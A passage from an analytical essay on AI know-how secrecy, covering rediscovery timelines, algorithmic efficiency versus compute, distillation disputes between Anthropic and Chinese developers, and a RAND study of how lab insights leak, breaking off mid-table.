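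Government audits alone would not have the same effect. If auditors can see the research but rivals cannot, the company still gets its twelve months of exclusive profit, and it has a reason to persuade the auditors that neuralese is less dangerous than it sounds.

The logic is sound, but it assumes that rivals can use what they learn right away. Collins's laser builders couldn't, and AI laboratories may not be able to either. If the technique stays secret for one month and rivals then need four more to get it working, the company has it to itself for five months and makes a $40 million profit. The argument also assumes that the advantage disappears once everyone has the technique. Suppose instead that neuralese makes models cheaper to run, and the company still earns an extra $10 million a month after its rivals catch up. Over the remaining 23 months of a two-year period, that adds $230 million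 and turns the one-month loss of $120 million into a gain of $110 million.

Disclosure would also reduce the reward for good techniques. A company that found a way to make reasoning both more capable and easier to read would lose its exclusive profits. Public money could pay for some of that research, but someone would have to decide which projects deserved it. A hidden project could also read everyone else's work and publish nothing. The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest for a technique that is expensive to develop, easy to copy and worth little once everyone has it. We can still only guess how well neuralese fits that description.

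### If someone else will find it anyway

These effects would all be small if other people soon rediscovered whatever one laboratory withheld. Hooker reports that researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, then reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988. Sandberg notes that independent inventors sometimes develop the same technology at almost the same time because the materials and demand for it already exist.

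Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in the 2009 version that Sandberg quotes, holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The unilateralist's curse lends the conjecture some support, since a single group can develop a technology that nearly everyone else rejects. If the conjecture is true of AGI, withholding know-how can't prevent AGI forever unless research effectively stops.

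But the conjecture leaves open when a capability will arrive and what will already exist when it does. Sandberg argues that even if people eventually find every technology, the order can strongly affect how dangerous they are. He thinks there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that Europeans brought. Similarly, if people had settled other planets before discovering nuclear weapons, a nuclear war would have been less likely to end humanity. The conjecture also allows for different designs with the same capability, such as an AGI that reasons in readable words and one that doesn't.

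How much time secrecy buys depends on how many others are looking. As a simple model, suppose that every team working on a problem has the same small chance of solving it in any period, independently of the others. Then:

average wait for rediscovery = 1 ÷ (number of teams × yearly rate of success per team)

If each team working independently had a hypothetical 5% a year rate of finding a secret idea, the first discovery would take 20 years on average with one team, two years with ten, and six months with forty. News that the idea works, such as OpenAI's announcement of o1, would shorten the wait by drawing in more teams. An idea might stay secret for many years if it is obscure and few people are pursuing it, but only for months if it is an obvious next step in a crowded field.

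The history of backpropagation supports both sides. It was reinvented twice, which suggests that its first inventors couldn't have suppressed it. But the first reinvention took 13 years and the second took 12 more, which would be a very long time in a race. Withholding an insight delays a technology only if the insight is the bottleneck, and neural networks also had to wait for suitable chips, so keeping backpropagation secret might have achieved little anyway.

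The most useful evidence for narrowing the disagreement would be a record of how long outside teams took to find important AI methods that companies had kept secret, without help from leaks, former employees or published hints. If this usually took a few weeks, controlling know-how could do little more than decide who gets a brief head start. If it took several years, safety research would have time to catch up, though someone would still have to check whether it did. It would also help to know whether teams working separately arrive at the same design or at different ones with the same abilities. If they usually arrive at the same design, withholding an insight will have little effect on the final form of AGI.

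Existing cases don't settle how quickly others would rediscover withheld know-how. The Chinchilla result, which by Buck's account several companies knew before anyone published it, suggests that rediscovery can be quick. DeepSeek's R1 isn't a clean test, because it followed OpenAI's announcement of o1. The historical record is also biased towards rediscovery, because people notice when two groups find the same thing, and sometimes argue about who was first, but they usually can't notice when a secret idea is lost and nobody finds it again. Sandberg mentions "sleeping beauties", technologies such as long-distance semaphore systems that lay unused for long periods although people already knew how to make them. These suggest that not everything arrives as soon as it becomes possible.

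### Telling which insights are safe

To improve the order in which insights arrive, people have to judge them before their effects are clear, and even those who do this for a living get it wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that would not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so he published it. According to Sandberg, American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

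Nielsen finds that informed people often disagree about which technologies are protective, and that each side considers its answer obvious. A shield against nuclear missiles, for example, can protect a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended promoting superintelligence, partly because it could help control the dangers of nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, and suggests that opinion may have shifted as public worries changed.

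Sandberg thinks a technology's risks are easiest to foresee when they follow from its defining features, or when it develops gradually and spreads slowly. Physicists could tell long before they built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy. The effects of general-purpose technologies are harder to predict, and most algorithmic insights are general-purpose. A method that makes training cheaper does so for both a medical model and one that designs weapons. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies as a "tech tree" to show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. Even if someone could draw such a map for AI, it would also help people who want the dangerous technologies to find them.

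Safety research is difficult to separate from capability research because it often raises capability too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model better behaved but also much more usable. A method for reading a model's internal workings might reveal a hidden goal, and it might also show engineers which parts of the network are wasting computation. Capability research can also help safety. The training that improved DeepSeek's model at mathematics also produced long chains of thought, which gave people more to monitor.

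Few insights are purely one or the other, so it makes more sense to judge each by how it changes the exposure described earlier. If publishing a result brought a needed safety technique forward by twelve months and the capability it must handle forward by three, the world would be exposed for nine months less. If another result brought the safety technique forward by three months and the capability by twelve, it would add nine months of exposure, even if it was published as safety research. Nobody has reliable figures for these estimates, and researchers who have spent years on a safety method have an obvious reason to be optimistic about it.

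Nielsen recommends that people re-examine these classifications regularly, with independent evaluations from varied sources. This advice is sensible and easy to follow for an ordinary technology, but harder to follow for an unpublished AI insight, because evaluators can't judge a method until someone explains it to them, and everyone who hears the explanation could pass it on. A laboratory can reduce that risk by consulting only a few outsiders, but this makes it less likely to consult someone who would have spotted a danger.

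## How much does know-how matter beside computing power?

Withholding a method hardly affects a rival that lacks the chips to use it, and a rival with plenty of chips may be able to manage without it. To compare methods with chips, researchers work out how much computing power a better method saves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the usual definition:

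effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The efficiency gain is how many times more compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as last year's, has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by last year's standard.

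### Making up for a fifth of the chips

Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a common estimate for 2012 to 2023. After t months, the efficiency gain is 2^(t/8). A developer with one fifth of its rival's compute draws level when this gain reaches five:

2^(t/8) = 5, so t = 8 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 months

The developer would need 18.6 months of progress while its rival kept using the old methods. If the rival copied each improvement, or found equally good ones, it would still have five times the developer's effective compute at the end.

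If a company's methods were 2.5 months ahead, matching Buck's estimate of its staff's foresight, the lead would be equivalent to about 24% more compute (2^(2.5/8) ≈ 1.24). Real gaps in compute are often much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At the same rate of progress, better methods would take almost 27 months to make up for a tenfold gap.

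### 809 models and one regression

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading developers have techniques that others lack or just use more compute. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They estimated each model's training compute as 6 × its number of weights × the number of tokens in its training data, and then fitted this equation:

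log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), so a score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The period effect covers progress shared by the whole field, the developer effect covers whatever makes one company's models consistently better at a given amount of compute, and the model effect is what remains unexplained.

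The formula 10^(effect ÷ 0.79) converts each effect into a multiple of compute. The effect for the last period was 0.69, so developers in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as the small developers that served as the baseline. Within companies, after allowing for release dates, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

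Compute explained only 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models, but Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared the first model to score above 15% on the test with the smallest model from a major developer that later did the same.

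| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Models passing 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 was trained with about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, more than enough to account for its higher score. Nvidia's Minitron 4B used about a fiftieth of the compute of Google's Flan-UL2 and scored slightly higher. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this reduction in compute.

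### What the regression can't separate

The 5,000-fold increase is much larger than the growth in compute at the frontier. Llama 2 70B was already behind the frontier when it came out in July 2023, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, four months earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, or roughly 13-fold over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Using the regression's slope, a 13-fold increase adds about 0.9 to the log-odds, only slightly more than the 0.7 from shared progress. The study is good evidence that a developer with far less compute will struggle to reach the frontier, but it probably overstates how much of the frontier's recent progress came from compute.

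OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute either. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues had to use estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they call substantially uncertain. If GPT-4.5 actually used a tenth of the estimated compute, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the puzzling negative model effect would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates, compute still contributed most at the frontier.

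The developer effects include better data, stronger engineering and distillation from larger models, as well as better methods. The regression estimates that Microsoft's models were 60 times as efficient as those of small developers. But Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text generated by larger models, and the regression counts only the compute that went into the smaller model. Some of Microsoft's apparent skill therefore probably reflects compute that other developers used for the larger models.

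For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which guard their methods closely, the estimates correspond to an advantage of roughly nine- to thirteenfold over small developers. The margins of error are so wide that none of the three estimates is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. The study therefore can't establish whether these companies' secret methods give them an edge.

The regression also counts the skill of running large clusters as compute, because a model appears there only if somebody managed to train it.

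Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. When these models are included, progress at the frontier depends less on scale, though scale remains the largest factor. The findings were similar on a second test, which used difficult mathematics problems, but there the shared gain was elevenfold and the spread within companies was 186-fold.

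Buck doubts that AI companies have much valuable secret know-how. He notes that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. But he thinks these developers relied heavily on distillation, so their methods may be further behind than their models. The regression fits his view reasonably well at the frontier but poorly below it, where some developers consistently get much more from the same compute.

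### How fast methods improve

The eight-month halving comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The other letters are constants, and E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became. They then treated each year's improvement in methods as equivalent to enlarging the model and the dataset by a fixed percentage each, and estimated those percentages from language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimated improvement was roughly threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period.

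They also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. One of them now calls this clearly false in Epoch AI's essay. He reports Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for it could lower the growth rate by a factor of up to nine. The assumption is a particular problem for studying secrecy, because it rules out from the start the possibility that one laboratory has better secret methods than another.

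Two studies from December 2025 cover newer models and find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. Its main method gives a sixfold improvement a year. A simpler check, based on models that match an earlier one with less compute, gives about tenfold, with individual results ranging from twofold to 400-fold.

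The other is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of several capability levels, it plots the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and draws a line through them. The median line shows a 16-fold improvement a year, and a weighted average shows about 60-fold. Its estimate after taking other evidence into account is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

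Critics had reason to doubt the higher figure. The trend lines for different capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and the average depends heavily on the steepest ones. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one critic said that developers may have tuned later models to the tests, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when answering. But when asked for a forecast, the critic predicted a roughly 13-fold reduction over the following year at one capability level, and the author also thought this likely. Both agreed that the old threefold figure is too low for developers who are catching up.

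Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is more cautious. He pooled four estimates, focusing mainly on how quickly the compute needed to run a model falls, and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He notes that existing sources disagree by an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's essay gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledges that the number might change from day to day.

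| Source | Improvement a year | Exclusive progress needed to offset a fivefold compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 21 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 18.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 10.8 months |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10-fold | 8.4 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 7 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 4.7 months |

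The bottom two rows need careful reading because MIRI's analysis measures catch-up, which is how quickly followers reach a level others have already reached. Followers can train on the leader's outputs, and they know that the goal is achievable. These advantages may bring them close to the leader quickly without helping them overtake it.

If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and methods account for about 40% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve tenfold, their share is nearly 60%. Most of this progress is available to every serious developer, so it speeds up the whole field without changing who is ahead. Controlling know-how would change the ranking by making some of the shared progress exclusive. For example, the 7.5-fold gain in the regression gave no company an advantage, but a company that had kept all of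 it to itself would in effect have had 7.5 times as many chips.

### A few inventions that pay off at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the network design that transformers replaced, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. These results do not fit the idea that the 22,000-fold gain came from thousands of small secrets, each worth protecting.

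They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. Extrapolating these results to the compute that developers used in 2023 gave a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla correction to model sizes multiplied the gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two innovations account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

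Both innovations save a larger multiple of compute the more compute a developer has. At the smallest scales studied, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold improvement, compared with about 32-fold from better hardware. The same public ideas gave large developers a thousands-fold improvement. Publishing the transformer therefore helped everyone, but especially the owners of large datacentres.

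The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions depend on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Critics also object that the study tests only a handful of changes and stops in 2023, before many of the techniques used in models like DeepSeek's. Gundlach and colleagues agree that later work, including reinforcement learning for reasoning, falls outside its scope. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as about ten times more pretraining compute would have, though it made answers more expensive to produce. Another large gain from one idea fits their general picture, but it is weak evidence about the many smaller techniques introduced since.

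Better data may explain much of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared two upgrades to GPT-2, which was released in 2019: replacing its model design with that of the recent OLMo-2, and replacing its main training data with a well-filtered modern collection. The better data contributed most of the gain in their small-scale experiment. Filtering methods are know-how that a developer can keep secret, but cleaning data also takes money and labour. A rival with a large budget can hire people to do that work without stealing anything.

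### Does finding new methods take compute?

If discovering new methods takes a lot of compute, whoever controls chips also controls much of the future know-how. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimates the compute and hardware used in the experiments that introduced each one.

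Developing the innovations often took little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 2 70B, and all the models ran on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no calculation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of them still required a lot of hardware at once. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would also have allowed about half.

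He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods dramatically. But among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical such innovation will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Caps at that level might slow discovery noticeably, and would still be far below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

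Barnett counted only the experiments reported in each original paper. He left out failed attempts, later tests on larger models, post-training and everything that closed laboratories didn't publish, so he probably underestimated how much computing power discovery took. On the other hand, researchers working under a cap would try to use less, and they might look for different ideas.

Gundlach and colleagues seem to disagree with him. They warn that limits on compute would also make important methods harder to discover. An innovation that helps mainly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without enough compute may discard it. The opposite mistake is common too. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The warning from Gundlach and colleagues is compatible with the earlier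 finding if a few people with eight chips can often invent a method, but only a large experiment can establish whether it is worth using in a frontier model.

Knowing which ideas survived the large tests is therefore among the most valuable know-how a laboratory has, especially to a rival with few chips. Epoch AI reports that AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, and that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more for experiments than for final training. Suppose a developer uses 70% of its compute for experiments and 30% to train its final model. If leaked results let it skip half of the experiments, it could use 65% for final training, more than doubling the compute for that model with the same chips.

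### When withholding know-how should matter most

Secrecy adds little to the lead of a developer that already has ten times more compute than its rivals. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways in which a developer with less compute might compensate: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and distilling the leader's models. Developers with more compute can also invent and copy, and they can run more experiments. Distillation favours the follower, and Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A leader with a tenfold advantage may therefore gain more by preventing distillation than by hiding its training methods.

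Know-how matters more when two developers have similar amounts of compute, because a method that doubles one side's efficiency is then equivalent to doubling its chips. It also matters more when compute is scarce for everyone because of an electricity shortage, slow chip production or a legal cap. If compute grew by only 1.5-fold a year while methods kept improving threefold, methods would account for 73% of the growth in effective compute, up from about 40%. But methods might not keep improving that fast. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the past improvement appeared only because developers kept buying more compute, so a cap on chips would slow progress in methods too.

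Know-how also matters more below the frontier. The fiftyfold reduction in training compute between Flan-UL2 and Minitron 4B was for a modest test score, but the same reduction for a dangerous capability would let many more organisations train a model that has it. If a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, a fiftyfold reduction would bring that down to 2 × 10²³. Withholding the efficient methods could delay a small group from training such a model itself, but the group could still download an open-weight model with the same capability if anyone had released one.

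The case for secrecy is probably strongest for a new method that changes what a given amount of compute can achieve. If reasoning improved performance as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have, it equalled almost 27 months of ordinary progress at the eight-month rate. Keeping such a method from a rival with plenty of chips could decide who leads for as long as the secret lasted. If the method depends on scale, keeping it from a rival with few chips would matter much less, because that rival would gain little from it. Most training tricks have smaller effects, and a laboratory that guarded all of them equally would devote much of its effort to protecting techniques that each save less than half of the compute.

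## How does know-how spread, and can a laboratory hold it back?

Rivals can still learn a laboratory's best methods if it doesn't publish them, because its researchers talk and change jobs, and rivals can study the products it sells. What a rival learns depends on the channel. A paper can describe an algorithm exactly but leave out the failed experiments. A researcher who joins a competitor remembers those failures but should leave the code behind.

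### From GPT-3 to a model outsiders could download

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. The paper described the model's architecture and most of its training settings. OpenAI did not release the weights or the software that spread the training over many chips. By the spring of 2022, companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea had trained comparable or better models, but none of them let outsiders download the weights. Meta was the first to do so, with OPT-175B in May 2022, though researchers had to apply for access to the full model.

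Groups that followed OpenAI pieced together the missing know-how from several sources. EleutherAI, a research collective, couldn't afford to test many training settings, so it based its own on those in the GPT-3 paper. It still worked on its code for more than a year before releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, a much smaller model than GPT-3, in February 2022. EleutherAI and Meta both built on Megatron-LM, training software that Nvidia had published. The chipmaker had good reason to publish it, since people who train large models buy chips. OpenAI could have kept its paper secret too, but it couldn't control what Nvidia released.

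Followers also needed chips. A cloud company gave EleutherAI its computing power for free, and French research agencies contributed €3 million worth to BLOOM, another open model. Meta could pay for its own computing power, and its timetable suggests that learning the method wasn't the slowest part. Once Meta committed people and chips, its team built OPT-175B in about 11 weeks, including 33 days of training, and published it about four months later. The project must therefore have started about a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper, and Meta may have spent part of that time acquiring skills.

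Published weights let many more people try out prompts and fine-tuning methods. They did little for the leading developers, which by 2022 had better models of their own and were short of chips and engineers rather than examples.

### What people carry with them

Staff who change employers take with them much of what papers omit, such as which ideas failed and how to tell when a training run is going wrong. They leave behind their colleagues and any tacit knowledge that the group holds collectively.

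When researchers change jobs, know-how moves both into and out of leading laboratories. Epoch AI notes that researchers leave OpenAI for companies with less compute, such as France's Mistral AI, but also leave universities for companies with more. Higher pay helps the leaders recruit, with junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A leading laboratory may therefore gain as much know-how through hiring as it loses through departures.

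Conversation works best for spreading short ideas. A researcher can tell a friend in one sentence that a technique still helps in very large models, which could save the friend's employer an expensive test, though the friend would still have to write the code. The physicists Collins studied needed repeated contact, so a single chat probably conveys little tacit knowledge.

Theft can deliver documents in bulk. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, he had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material while pursuing work with technology companies in China. The files concerned Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, so a rival would have learned more from them about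 running a datacentre than about designing a model. The verdict came more than three and a half years after the copying began. It may deter other employees, but it can't remove knowledge that anyone has already gained from the files. Prosecutors didn't need to prove that anybody had used the files to build a better system, so the case doesn't show how much they would have helped.

### Proof that it can be done

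Epoch AI compares news of a breakthrough to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others realise that they can too and try harder. For example, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several laboratories likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute.

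The GPT-3 paper probably had a similar effect. Some researchers worried afterwards that the paper was more dangerous than the model, because it showed how much a developer could gain just by training at a larger scale. But news of a result often speeds up work that has already begun. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, recalled that colleagues there started building larger language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 gave the organisation a further push. It's therefore hard to say how much of DeepMind's later progress came from the paper.

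### What a model's answers give away

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, which can pass on some of the original model's abilities without revealing how they were developed. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

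DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on answers from its own model, R1. The one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that this training takes only about 4 billion tokens of text, whereas DeepSeek pretrained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion.

A distilled model often lacks the broad factual knowledge of the original and can easily end up doing better on tests than in ordinary use. Epoch AI also expects that a company relying on distillation would still need to set up its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. Such a company has to collect answers again whenever the leader releases a new model, but it can do so very quickly. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer MiniMax of redirecting nearly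 half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

Anthropic made that accusation in February 2026, along with similar ones against DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models. In June it wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. It wanted the government's help. Export controls at the time did not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026). In September it published new figures for Moonshot, reported in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

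The exchange counts below come from Anthropic. The last column is a rough calculation. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens per exchange, and the table uses that average for the others.

| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic made the claim | Tokens at 7,700 an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | 1 billion |
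| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | 100 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 | 220 billion |
| Moonshot, May to July | Over 23 million | September 2026 | 180 billion |

If these figures are roughly right, every campaign except DeepSeek's collected more than the 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw the same activity in some cases. Outsiders can't check these claims without the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and argues that distillation explains much of China's progress and so strengthens the case for restricting chips. China's Commerce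 Ministry says such accusations have "no factual or legal basis", according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests, including programming, but not Claude Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, cited information held by the US government and said that Moonshot had distilled Fable on a large scale to develop K3 (The Insider, *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*). Some AI researchers objected that there was no evidence, and others credited K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

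Some evidence does not depend on the US government or Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That strongly suggests that its training data contained text written by Claude, but Moonshot might have collected that text deliberately, bought it from a data supplier or picked it up from web pages, as DeepSeek says it did with text from OpenAI's models.

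Fable probably did not shape most of K3, because Moonshot had only about 18 days of public access to Fable 5 before it announced K3. Fable 5 was available to the public for three days in June, until Anthropic switched it off, and then again from 1 July. That was long enough for Moonshot to gather material for the last stages of training. In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly passing nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days, mostly to the Opus models rather than Fable.

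Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. Both sides could be partly right, because a developer can improve the architecture before pretraining and distil afterwards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, while limits on computing power mainly affect the large pretraining runs. Measuring how much Claude's answers helped would require training K3 again without them, which only Moonshot could do.

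The most useful later evidence comes from people who spoke to Reuters anonymously in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the version carried by The Business Times, quotes one source as saying that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot down. As data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to get, the source said, the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Another person said that the safeguards were partly responsible for the delay to GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI). If these sources are right, both companies had been relying on distillation to some extent, and American laboratories can make it harder. But a laboratory's safeguards are less useful if its rivals can get similar answers from another company's model.

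### What a four-month lag measures

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how far followers are behind. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that they had trailed the frontier by a fairly constant margin, and the organisation put the lag at about four months in May. It's tempting to conclude that secrets last four months. But the lag measures the time between the releases of models with similar capabilities, and a method may have been secret for much longer than that:

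observed lag = (time from the leader's discovery to the follower's release) − (time from the leader's discovery to its own release)

DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first released o1. By Buck's account, OpenAI had kept the advance to itself for ten months before releasing o1, which would put R1 about 14 months after the discovery. The gap between releases leaves out those ten months, so a laboratory that releases its models later will seem to have a smaller lead, even if it guards its methods just as well.

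The lag can also exaggerate how long it takes to learn a method. Epoch AI observes that even a developer that knew how to reproduce a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own. That would leave only one month of a four-month lag for everything else. A month is probably too short to learn and rebuild everything, so followers may have worked out the method before the release, found another one or distilled the new model.

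The lag also depends on chips. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in capabilities between American and Chinese companies hasn't changed much because the overall gap in computing power hasn't either. The lag could therefore stay constant even if no know-how leaked. One of Reuters's sources said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power outside China. Its lag would then probably grow, even though its engineers would know as much as before.

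### How RAND's experts rated the leaks

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out to list the ways know-how could leak from a laboratory and what it would take to stop them. They consulted 20 experts in AI research, AI safety, and hardware and software security, ten in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts answered yes or no to whether attackers of different strengths could carry out each kind of attack and whether a laboratory could counter it. The team converted the combined answers into scores from 1 to 5, looked for places where the attackers seemed stronger than the defences, and adjusted its recommendations. It then asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to comment on a draft.

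The scores measure what 20 people thought feasible, not how often it happens. Laboratories seldom announce leaks and often don't know about them, so nobody has good statistics to check the scores against.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 "attack vectors" in nine categories, which include breaking into software, misusing passwords, surveillance, physical intrusion, tampering by suppliers and recruiting insiders. Most come from RAND's earlier work on protecting weights. The team added six for insights, mainly because people can communicate insights to each other. The experts thought several attacks were feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, because they exploit carelessness rather than technical weakness.

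They consistently gave human channels the highest priority. These include deliberate spying, but also employees who reveal too much in casual conversation, at social events or in conference talks. Technical controls alone can't prevent either. The finding is consistent with what Collins saw among the laser builders, though he studied willing exchanges rather than espionage.

AI tools create a newer risk. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's software might show an employee something the company meant to keep from them, without the employee or their colleagues intending it.

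### Five levels, and a recipe in four parts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then describe five cumulative levels of security, each designed for a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Resources behind the attack | What changes for the laboratory |
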